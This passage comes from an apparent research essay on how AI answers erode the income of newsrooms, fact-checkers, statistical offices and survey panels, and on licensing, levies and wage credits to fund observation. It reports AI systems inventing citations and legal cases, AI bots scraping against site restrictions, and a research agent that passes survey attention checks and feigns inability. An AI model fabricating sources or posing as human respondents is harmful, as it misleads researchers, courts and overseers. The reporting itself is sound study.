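Cao cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, that found fabricated citations in at least 50. Three to five experts had already reviewed each of those 50 papers without catching the fabrications, though they could have looked up the references. Courts, by contrast, have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, and Cao reports that lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing them. Lawyers don't find citations any easier to check than reviewers do, but they face much greater penalties for failing to check them.

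### When AI could make facts pay

AI could also shift the local paper's finances in the other direction. Suppose chatbots have reduced the paper's share of the value of an investigation to 10 percent, so it can earn $5,000 from one that costs $10,000.

AI may make the investigation cheaper. If reading documents costs $7,000 and visiting homes costs $3,000, and AI cuts the cost of reading by 90 percent, the total falls to $3,700 and the paper goes ahead. If the two costs are reversed, the total falls only to $7,300 and the paper doesn't go ahead. AI may therefore lead to more investigations based on existing records and fewer that require someone to go and look. Overseers need the opposite, because AI systems can already search the records.

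AI could also increase overall demand for information. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite studies finding that earlier news aggregators did this, which can send more visitors to publishers. The newspaper would break even at a 10 percent share if 100,000 people valued the answer instead of 50,000, which is plausible for a national scandal but not for most local stories. Li asks for a threshold at which gains in readership outweigh lost visits, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's formula gives one for a given stock of information. If AI halves the share of reading time that goes to publishers, the value of new information has to double, or its cost has to halve, to keep the flow the same.

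The remaining possibility is that AI companies pay for facts themselves. They have good reason to, since customers may leave a chatbot that gets things wrong. Vincent and colleagues add that people provide better data when they share in the gains. Suppose this answer is worth $6,000 to the AI industry. A company with the entire market would be willing to cover the missing $5,000. But if three companies split the market equally, the answer is worth only $2,000 to each, and each would prefer the other two to pay, because it can copy the answer once the paper prints it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet similarly argue that a monopolist would take care to leave publishers enough visits from readers to survive, while competing AI companies might not.

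An exclusive deal would give one company a reason to pay, but then only its customers would learn why the rows were missing. The company's advantage might not last either, since AI companies also train models on the outputs of competitors' models. Licensing schemes and collective bargaining are attempts to make several companies pay at once.

The optimistic outcome therefore requires AI to cut the cost of first-hand observation, not just desk work, at least as fast as it cuts publishers' income, unless new readers or AI companies make up the difference. It also requires people who gather facts for their own use to keep sharing them. Economists have not yet measured most of these quantities.

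The answer may also differ between kinds of knowledge. Li points out that news depends on attention, while science has patents, grants and subscriptions, so lost visits should matter less to scientists. But she expects science to become more like news in this respect if people come to reach scientific work mainly through AI. A statistical office earns little or nothing from visits and depends on legislators for its budget. Legislators may become less willing to fund it if people get its figures from a chatbot and never learn that the office produced them.

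## What has happened to newsrooms, official statistics and surveys

Premise 5 is that AI is weakening the institutions that pay for observation. Their decline is easy to document, but it is harder to show that AI is the cause, because many of them were already shrinking when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Researchers have measured how AI answers affect visits to websites, but they haven't shown how many reporting jobs have been lost as a result.

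### Newspapers and reporters

About 5,400 newspapers remain in the United States, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004, according to *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Local News Initiative at Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Medill counted about 6,400 in the spring of 2022, so some 2,500 of the roughly 3,500 lost papers were lost before ChatGPT was released.

Closures have since sped up, with 170 papers closing between July 2025 and August 2026. The number of counties with no local news source rose by 26 in a year to 238, the largest annual rise in at least five years. Medill attributes the closures mostly to the continued fall in print advertising and to the price of newsprint, which rose by nearly 18 percent, partly because American mills had closed or stopped making it. Poynter, a journalism institute, adds that long-standing independent owners often have no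 successor. Medill also mentions slower growth in digital income, and AI may have contributed to closures that way, but a weekly that closes because its owner retires would probably have closed without AI.

The number of reporters has fallen further than the number of papers. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) reports the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. The organization campaigns for public support for local journalism, so it has an interest in the result. Its 2025 figure (8.2) isn't strictly comparable because the method has changed.

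The same project looked at what the remaining reporters cover. In 77 percent of counties, it found no education article from the first three months of 2026 that named a local community. The share was 76 percent for health and 82 percent for transport. The analysis used about 182,000 articles with a clear local reference, or roughly 60 per county, and it probably missed some stories in small papers. Even so, it suggests that the first observations to disappear are those of school board meetings, of clinics that have stopped taking patients and, in the invented town, of the two missing rows in the lead table.

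In southern Illinois, a 130-mile stretch across five counties now has essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional paper, the Southern Illinoisan, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work at the paper, told Medill that in the most distant counties "no one's getting there routinely."

### Whether AI answers keep readers away

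In May 2024, Google began showing all US users AI Overviews, generated summaries that usually appear above the ordinary links. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how these summaries affect clicks. They recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summary before the page appeared and moved the links up to fill the gap. More than 95 percent of people in this group and the control group noticed no change or weren't sure.

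When Google had a summary to show, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, while people whose summary was hidden clicked 0.61 times. The summary therefore cut clicks by 38 percent, though Agarwal and Sen give 39.8 percent in a later account of the experiment. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Links inside the summaries supplied only about 8 percent of all clicks, so they did little to offset the loss. Participants found searching no harder without the summaries.

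The effect across all searches is smaller, because Google had a summary for only about 42 percent of them. On the rest, people clicked about 0.63 times per search. Overall, the average search led to 0.53 clicks with AI Overviews on and 0.62 with them off, a loss of about a sixth. The participants were active desktop users of one browser, and the April 2026 draft has no separate result for news sites. A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, also found that AI in search sends publishers fewer visitors without making users happier, as Lazuk (2026) discusses in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*.

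*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found a much smaller loss for Wikipedia. It compared traffic to about 500,000 English articles with traffic to the German and French articles on the same subjects. Google didn't show AI summaries by default in Germany or France until 2025, so traffic to those articles gives a rough estimate of what would have happened without the summaries. From May to December 2024, the English articles got about 100 million fewer visits a month from search engines, a drop of 5.45 percent relative to the German articles and 4.82 percent relative to the French ones.

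The two results are closer than they look. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's visitors are in the United States, where the summaries first became standard. If the entire loss came from American readers, it would be about 13 percent of their visits, close to the one-sixth loss in the experiment. Google also showed fewer summaries in 2024 than in 2026. Google disputes how the study measures visits from search, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

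Chatbots can also reduce visits by replacing the search altogether. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. ChatGPT also sent a smaller share of its referrals to sites that rely on advertising than Google did. Part of the gap in visits does not harm publishers, because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that would not have led them to a news site, such as shortening an e-mail.

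Shi and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people search less once they use ChatGPT. Among households that took it up, weekly searches had fallen by about 39 percent after 20 to 30 weeks, relative to households that took it up later. But people who start using a chatbot may be changing their habits anyway. A test less affected by this problem came in February 2025, when OpenAI gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account. Their ordinary searches showed no detectable overall change, although households that had searched little before cut back by about a third. ChatGPT has grown since then, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported that its search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

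### The industry's own figures

Figures from publishers and traffic companies are usually larger, and they lack a comparison group. The publisher Ziff Davis says its visits from Google's unpaid results fell about 37 percent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Digital Content Next, a trade group, surveyed its members in mid-2025 and found that visits from Google over eight weeks were down a median of 10 percent from a year earlier, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Medill reports that visits to local newspapers' websites dropped 50 percent, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

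*Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that visits to the 50 largest US news sites fell 37 percent, from 4.9 billion in July 2024 to 3.1 billion in July 2026. Starting from July 2024 exaggerates the decline, because a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race that month. Measured from July 2023, the fall is about 22 percent. But the list leaves out sites that lost enough visitors to drop out of the top 50, so the figures may also understate the decline.

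Search summaries can't explain all of this decline. Search supplied about 32 percent of visits in 2024 and 30 percent in 2026, so visits from other sources must have fallen by roughly a third too. Some of those readers may now ask a chatbot instead of opening a news site, but others have moved to social media, newsletters and individual writers. Visits to Substack newsletters nearly tripled in three years. The New York Times, the BBC and the Guardian also had more visits in July 2026 than in July 2023.

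Small sites seem to have lost the most search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) uses data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites. Over two years, visits from search fell by 60 percent at sites with fewer than 10,000 page views a day and by 22 percent at sites with more than 100,000. Total page views fell by only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year without a big election. Larger publishers made up some of the loss through apps, e-mail and readers who came directly. A local paper has fewer ways to do this and is more likely to be the only observer in its area.

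AI systems send few readers back. Chatbots account for less than 1 percent of the referrals that Chartbeat records and 0.4 percent of visits to Tobitt's 50 sites. Being visible to AI systems may still benefit a site. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that large publishers that told AI companies not to crawl their sites had about 7 percent fewer visits within six weeks than publishers that hadn't. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found Reddit, which AI Overviews often link to, gained comments and commenters.

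### From lost visits to lost reporting

A newspaper that gets most of its income from print subscriptions could lose half its web visitors and keep all its reporters. Premise 5 therefore also requires evidence that losing visits reduces income and that losing income reduces jobs, and that evidence is limited.

Zhao and Berman looked for the link in job advertisements and didn't find it. Among the newspaper publishers they studied, the share of new postings for editorial and content jobs rose after ChatGPT's release. But the study focused mainly on the period before May 2024, when visits from search were still stable. Job advertisements also don't show how many people a publisher has dismissed.

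McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. Keierleber (2026) obtained a recording of a staff meeting held two months later and reported on it in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. Executives said the company had lost 39 percent of its unique visitors and 17 percent of its paying digital subscribers in a year. They presented a plan to hand repeated tasks to AI agents and to launch websites about crime, the outdoors and college sport, some with AI-generated articles, but they said little about local news.

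A person close to the decision told the New York Times that the 90 layoffs weren't about AI. The company also has heavy debts, and its hedge-fund owner has been cutting costs since 2020. If AI answers took a sixth of McClatchy's search visitors, they would account for only a small part of the 39 percent. AI's share could be much larger if readers have also replaced whole visits with chatbot conversations, but nobody outside the company can tell from the published figures how large it is.

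AI has also made some reporting possible. *AI and the Future of News 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) describes a conference at which Ryan McNeill of Reuters explained how the agency investigated atrocities under Bashar al-Assad in Syria. Reporters took tens of thousands of photographs of documents from the regime's security forces, and AI tools translated, indexed and searched them. The investigation exposed a plan to move a mass grave. The reporters might never have got through all the material without the tools, but they had to photograph the documents first. Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi, whose small newsroom covers Nigeria, said that AI had allowed it to take on more work but "cannot give you data that is not already available."

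Developers train models on news. In 2023 the Washington Post analysed C4, a large collection of web text used to train several early language models, and found that half of its ten largest sources were news outlets. Companies now disclose less about their training text. Nobody seems to have measured whether models answer questions less accurately about places that have lost their newspapers. A fairly simple test would be to ask a model the same questions about schools and water in counties with and without a newspaper, and check the answers by telephone.

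### Fact-checkers

The number of fact-checking organisations has fallen less than their income. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked them since 2014, counted 437 active projects in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but up from about 180 in 2016. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) reports that more than 30 projects stopped publishing in 2025 and only 10 started. The US count fell from 65 to 61. The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker column after its author took a buyout.

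The largest single shock came in early 2025, when Meta ended the programme through which it had paid US organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. Half a year later, the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) found no dramatic decline in the number of projects, but funding has since tightened. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. In a survey of more than 100 fact-checkers by the International Fact-Checking Network, three quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the past year. A count of projects doesn't show such cuts, because an organisation that loses half its staff still counts as one project.

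AI isn't known to have caused any of these closures, but it has changed fact-checkers' workload. Tai Nalon, founder of the Brazilian organisation Aos Fatos, told the Reuters Institute conference that 16 percent of the 619 claims her team checked in 2025 involved AI-generated content, up from 7 percent the year before. Aos Fatos and other organisations also use AI to find claims worth checking, which lets a small team monitor far more material than its members could read themselves.

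When a fact-checking organization closes, its staff stop making the phone calls and tracing the sources that put counter-evidence online for the first time. AI researchers use fact-checkers' verdicts as the answer keys for many of the tests described earlier, including those built on PolitiFact and AVeriTeC. It is mostly unknown how much companies rely on fact-checks to train or monitor their own products, or how having fewer fact-checks affects that training and monitoring.

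### Official statistics

Statistical offices have had serious losses too, and AI has played no visible part in them. The oldest problem is that fewer people answer surveys. In the US survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, participation fell from about 90 percent of sampled households in 2013 to less than 70 percent in 2025. In Britain, the response rate of the Labour Force Survey fell below 18 percent in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual estimates from the survey for several months.

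A low response rate leaves more room for error, though it doesn't necessarily make a figure wrong. Suppose 5 percent of workers are unemployed, and 20 percent of people with jobs answer the survey but only 15 percent of the unemployed do. The raw answers will then show unemployment of 3.8 percent. Statisticians can correct for known differences, such as the ages of people who answer, but not for differences they have no other way of seeing.

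Funding problems have also weakened official statistics. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it lacked the resources, and cut its sample elsewhere by about 15 percent on average. It fills the gaps with estimates based on other prices, and a reader who sees only the published monthly figure can't tell how many prices the bureau collected. Because nobody interviewed households about October during that autumn's government shutdown, the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, the first missing month since the series began in 1948.

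The US government also ended some data collection deliberately. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture cancelled its annual report on how many households struggle to afford food, calling it redundant and politicised. Earlier that year, the government dismantled the aid agency USAID, which ended American support for the Demographic and Health Surveys. These surveys had sent interviewers to households in about 90 countries since 1984. In countries that don't register most births and deaths, such surveys are often the best source on how many children die.

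On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak hiring and lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. He said the numbers were rigged but offered no evidence. Such revisions are routine, because many employers send in their figures late. In Argentina, Marco Lavagna, the head of the national statistics institute, resigned in February 2026 when the government postponed an updated inflation index. Neither episode shows that anyone falsified a number. But an official who has seen a colleague lose her job over an unwelcome figure may hesitate to report the next one, and an overseer can't detect that hesitation from the published figures.

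AI systems do learn from official figures. The program that estimates poverty from satellite images, for example, learned partly from the Demographic and Health Surveys. Forecasting models learn from questions that official figures settle, and no official figure exists to settle a question about unemployment in October 2025. Nobody has measured how much the cancelled data collections will harm AI training or oversight. These cases support the argument's conclusion that ground truth is deteriorating, but they contradict its premise that AI is the reason.

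### Surveys answered by software

AI directly threatens surveys of the public. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that takes online surveys and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. He gave it details of a made-up person, such as age, income and politics, and it answered in character. It also imitated the way people read, move a mouse and type, including their mistakes.

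Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood's agent passed 99.8 percent of them. When he gave it tasks that are easy for a machine but hard for most people, it could pretend to be unable to do them. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers, at a cost of about five cents each, would have changed who was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

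The study shows what such an agent could do but doesn't estimate how many are already answering surveys. Surveys had unreliable respondents before AI agents existed. In 2022 the Pew Research Center asked people in an online survey open to volunteers whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 percent of those under 30 said yes. A bored person clicking at random adds noise, but an agent can give consistent, plausible answers that push a result in a chosen direction.

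Online panel companies, including Prolific and CloudResearch, now offer tools that check respondents' behaviour for signs of automation. Most of the evidence on how well these tools work comes from the companies themselves, and someone can adjust an AI agent until it passes. Checking respondents' identities is a stronger defence, though it costs money and may put honest people off. Some surveys were already better protected. Pew, for instance, recruits its main panel by posting invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so nobody can enrol many agents through a web form, although a real panel member could still let an agent answer for her.

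If online surveys become unreliable, overseers lose the cheapest way to learn what people think, feel and have experienced, and researchers lose a way to study AI. Agarwal and Sen, for example, recruited their participants through Prolific. Their study was less vulnerable to fake responses than most because they required each person to have 20 days of varied browsing history, which is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire.

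Surveys are also used in training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the resulting rules. If AI agents had filled in that survey, the company would have trained its model on the preferences of other models and called them public opinion. Paid raters present a similar risk. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues gave 44 online workers a summarising task and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the summaries came from a language model. There is no good current estimate for the raters that AI companies employ.

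### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Wikipedia's volunteer editors come from among its readers, so fewer visits may eventually mean fewer editors. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that visits by people had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, and blamed AI answers and social media. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study which found that articles resembling what ChatGPT would write lost readers after ChatGPT's launch, with weaker evidence that editing fell.

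AI developers have relied heavily on Wikipedia. It made up 4.5 percent of the training mixture for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, and several of the fact-checking tests described earlier use it as their source of evidence. But Wikipedia forbids its editors to publish original research, so they mostly organise what reporters, scientists and statisticians have already found. If it had fewer editors, Wikipedia would lose corrections, summaries and volunteers' own photographs, but few facts that weren't already published elsewhere.

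Users of the programmers' forum Stack Overflow asked around 200,000 questions a month at its height in the mid-2010s, but fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. The decline began years before ChatGPT, and complaints about unfriendly moderators are nearly as old as the site. Still, AI's share of the decline is easier to estimate here than for newspapers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early chatbot was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to the other sites.

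Many of the lost posts would have been first-hand observations, such as a report that a new version of a program crashes on a certain type of computer. Stack Overflow and its sister sites supplied another 2 percent of LLaMA's training mixture. Yet coding models have improved greatly while the forum has emptied. This is probably in part because agents can test programs themselves, which makes Stack Overflow a poor guide to what would happen if the last reporter left southern Illinois.

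## Ways to pay for and protect observation

AI agents can test a program by themselves, but they can't observe a school board meeting in southern Illinois unless somebody sends a reporter or sets up a camera. AI companies, governments, donors and readers could all pay for that. An overseer might ask three questions about each source of money:

- Does it pay for new observation, or only for articles and data that already exist?
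- Can the observer report things that the payer would rather not hear?
- Does it reach small and local sources?

The table gives rough answers for typical cases.

| Source of support | Status | New observation? | Independent of the payer? | Small and local sources? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing deals | Exist | Not necessarily | Partly | Rarely |
| Payment per crawl or use | Exists on a small scale | Indirectly | Mostly | Possibly |
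| Bargaining laws and levies | Exist in a few countries | If tied to jobs | Depends on the rules | Depends on the formula |
| Tax credits for reporters' wages | Exist in a few places | Yes | Mostly | Where a newsroom survives |
| Grants | Exist | Usually | Depends on the donor | Yes, but few |
| Public broadcasters and statistical offices | Exist | Yes | With legal protection | Often |
| Commissioned tests of AI systems | Mostly proposed | Yes | If someone else picks the observers | If the sample includes them |

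### Licensing deals

AI companies mainly pay publishers for the right to train models on their articles and the right to retrieve current articles when a user asks a chatbot a question. Rob Kelly had logged 99 of these deals by September 2026, and The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training rights are becoming less common in them. This shift probably helps new reporting, because a company can train on an archive even if the publisher stops reporting, but it can't retrieve this week's news unless somebody gathers it.

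Most contracts are secret, so the known sums come from press reports. Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to *Why journalism is our best defence against confidently wrong AI* (Prospect, 2025). That is about 1 percent of the $2 billion the Times says its output costs. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's deals with the publishers of the Times of India and the Indian Express may be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

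The magazine publisher People Inc. describes its agreement with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Under a flat fee, a publisher earns the same this year whether or not it investigates anything, though it may need good reporting to get the deal renewed. The money may not reach reporters. *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated* points out that these deals are between corporations and journalists benefit only indirectly.

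Some publishers think the market for licensing deals with AI companies is closing. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) cites a publishing executive who said in London that talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and a media consultant who considers that market effectively closed. These are anecdotes, and large publishers are still signing deals. Davies reported in late November that Condé Nast had a new multi-year deal with Meta, and Tobitt lists Google's recent agreements with CNN and Reach, a British newspaper group.

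Small publishers have less reason to be optimistic. Prospect notes that most local outlets can't afford to negotiate, and Sulzberger says that AI companies have offered many of them nothing. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, who co-founded an independent Australian publisher, says that anyone who expects licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves".

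Licensing also makes newsrooms depend on companies they should scrutinise. No reported contract gives an AI company control over coverage, and the New York Times is still suing OpenAI while licensing its articles to Amazon. But a smaller publisher that gets a tenth of its income from one AI company might hesitate to investigate that company in the year its contract expires.

### Payment per page or per answer

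Metered payment could provide income for publishers too small to negotiate deals. TollBit, whose technology more than 7,000 sites have installed, uses pay per crawl, which sends bots to a gate where they pay the site's price or leave. Under the newer pay per use, a publisher earns money only when its page contributes to an answer. Pachal reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, switched to pay per use in July 2026, and that Google and Microsoft are testing similar schemes.

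Charging AI bots for access to a site works only if they can't or don't scrape it without paying. Sulzberger cites a study in which about 30 percent of scrapes by AI bots violated a site's explicit restrictions.

Prices are also low. Exa, a data broker, charges AI developers $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. Brokers generally don't pay for the pages they take from the web. Even if the local paper in the invented town could charge the same price and keep all of it, it would have to sell its story about the missing rows in the lead table 10 million times to pay for the $10,000 investigation, or 200 times for each of the town's 50,000 residents.

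The Internet Licensing Collective instead charges an AI company one fee for the work of all its members. In November 2026 Yahoo became its first customer, for an AI search engine called Scout. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that publishers of any size can join and that the fee rises with the AI company's revenue. Mather Economics, an analytics firm for publishers, estimates that such licences could eventually bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. There is little evidence for this estimate yet, because the collective has only one customer and the fee is undisclosed.

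The collective divides the money according to how a product uses each page. An excerpt in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) gives the example that using an article to check a fact might earn a publisher a smaller share than other uses. But an overseer may value fact-checking most. If a page about the lead table stops a chatbot from telling people that the water is safe, the page may have done a lot of good without appearing in the answer.

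Pachal cites an analysis of 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieves appears in its final answers. He argues that the uncited pages still have value. Paying for use also rewards popular subjects over important ones, and it may reward a site that rewrites a local paper's story if the chatbot retrieves the rewrite. None of these schemes pays more for a fact because somebody checked it carefully.

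### How much journalism AI companies need

AI companies may not pay much for journalism because they may not need much of it. In its court filings, OpenAI says it sought a broad range of text for training and did not target news. Google tested the value of news to its search engine by hiding European publishers' pages from 1 percent of users in eight countries for about ten weeks. In 2025 it reported that use fell by less than 1 percent and that advertising revenue did not measurably change. The test is better evidence than either side's claims, but Google had an interest in the result because it was negotiating with publishers, and findings about a search engine may not apply to chatbots.

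Meta's willingness to pay suggests that news has some commercial value, and Sulzberger quotes a Microsoft vice president saying that premium content "meaningfully improves response quality." But a company needs good answers to the questions its users often ask. Few users will ask about two missing rows in one town's lead table, and hardly any will leave if nobody has investigated them. An overseer grading an answer about that town's water still needs the investigation, so commercial needs are a poor guide to how much observation is needed for oversight.

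### Copyright cases

Publishers could demand more if the law required AI companies to get permission to train on their work. The main US case combines lawsuits by the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide central questions without a trial, including whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein approved 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November. He had not yet ruled when the article appeared five days later.

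OpenAI argues in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that nobody owns facts, however much work it took to report them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The publishers emphasise the 10.8 million articles they say OpenAI and Microsoft took, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026).

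OpenAI also says its economist found that people who adopted ChatGPT visited the plaintiffs' sites no less often. The experiments that found fewer clicks tested Google's summaries, so they don't contradict that finding.

If the Times wins its claim over training, the money may not pay for much new observation. According to OpenAI's memorandum, more than 95 percent of the Times works in the case date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two thirds from before 1981. The payment would therefore be for an archive, although the Times could choose to spend it on reporters. The dispute over ChatGPT's web browsing matters more for current reporting, because it concerns articles that ChatGPT reads to answer today's questions.

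The US government supports OpenAI's position on training in the New York Times copyright case. AP's *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* quotes the Justice Department's view that the public benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm." The government's filing (United States, 2026) adds that independent and start-up media use language models for journalism too. But Stiglitz, whose model predicts that AI can reduce the supply of news, joined a brief for the plaintiffs.

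A federal appeals court in Philadelphia gave publishers more encouraging news on 29 September, when it ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material derived from Westlaw's summaries of legal points to build a search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The decision doesn't bind Judge Stein, whose court is in a different circuit.

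The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court is between Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, and Google. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges that a chatbot's retrieval and reuse of news articles can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), this can happen when the chatbot's answers let people skip the article or when scraping gets past a paywall. Facts remain free to use. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treats the questions about training as inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles.

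The judges don't have to follow this advice. Even if they do, a right to refuse is worth little to a publisher that can't afford to use it. Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can.

### Local papers in court

Sulzberger says the Times's lawsuit has cost more than $20 million, which few other newsrooms could pay. Thirty-five local publishers with around 400 papers have therefore sued OpenAI and Microsoft together. Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026) stresses that the publishers send reporters to council meetings and school board hearings. Kent Reporter's *Local newspapers’ AI lawsuit is a righteous battle* (2026) complains that AI companies left small papers out when they began paying large ones.

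Unions and other groups have joined the campaign. Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2 November 2026) describes a brief that the organization filed on 30 October together with the NewsGuild union, an association of Hispanic publications and several other groups. They argue that AI companies' unpaid use of news threatens community journalism.

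R Street Institute's *Local News Could Lose in The New York Times vs. OpenAI Case* (2026) argues that a victory for the Times could hurt local news if AI companies bought licences from a few large publishers and dropped everyone else, while AI tools became more expensive for small newsrooms.

Neither outcome would give the town's paper ownership of the facts it discovers. The "hot news" doctrine comes closer to protecting the work of discovering them. It dates from 1918, when the US Supreme Court let the Associated Press stop a rival from copying its fresh war news and selling it to other newspapers. Nieman Reports' *A Potential Weapon Against Content Thievery* suggests that the doctrine could help against AI scrapers. But courts have narrowed it considerably since 1918, and in 2011 the federal appeals court in New York rejected an attempt by banks to use it. A strong version would also have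 a downside for the public, since a chatbot might have to wait a day or two before telling residents about lead in their water.

### Bargaining laws and levies

Some governments have made technology companies negotiate with publishers. A 2021 Australian law lets the government force a platform into arbitration if the platform doesn't reach deals with publishers. Google and Meta signed deals reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year in total, without the government formally applying the law to either. The contracts were mostly secret and didn't generally require publishers to hire anyone. In 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals, and the government proposed a charge that large platforms could reduce by paying publishers.

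Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there, and local outlets lost a major source of readers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which an independent collective distributes mainly according to the hours journalists work. This formula rewards newsrooms for employing people, so it supports new observation better than paying for clicks or archives would. But an hour spent rewriting press releases can count as much as an hour spent reporting at the water department, and the money now depends on one company.

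Both laws target search engines and social media more than chatbots. A levy on AI companies' revenue could cover chatbots and would avoid the need to negotiate with each publisher. But it would also give politicians new money to distribute, so it would matter a great deal who decided which newsrooms got it.

### Collective bargaining

Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have political influence, rules adapt slowly and governments struggle to coordinate. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers of information form joint ventures, pool their data and negotiate with AI companies as a group. The terms could include both payment and restrictions on how a company uses the data.

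Three AI companies might each value an investigation at $2,000 but hope that the others will cover the $5,000 it still needs. The town's newspaper could solve this problem by joining a group that negotiates with all three. Each company could then pay about $1,667, which is less than the investigation is worth to it. This works only if the group can keep the findings from a company that refuses to pay, at least for a while.

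The main legal obstacle is competition law, which often forbids rivals from agreeing on prices. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators to publish a safe harbour, a clear statement of which joint ventures are legal. They acknowledge that a group with too much power could become a cartel. Large members might negotiate terms that suit them and leave local newspapers with almost nothing. The Internet Licensing Collective is an early test of collective licensing, but it falls well short of the broad coalition Vincent and colleagues have in mind.

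### Paying reporters' wages

Governments can pay for observation by covering part of a reporter's wages. Canada has raised its tax credit to 35 percent of a journalist's salary, up to C$29,750 a year. In 2024 New York State set aside $30 million a year for three years for credits of up to $25,000 per worker. Illinois offers $15,000 for each existing journalist and $25,000 for each new position.

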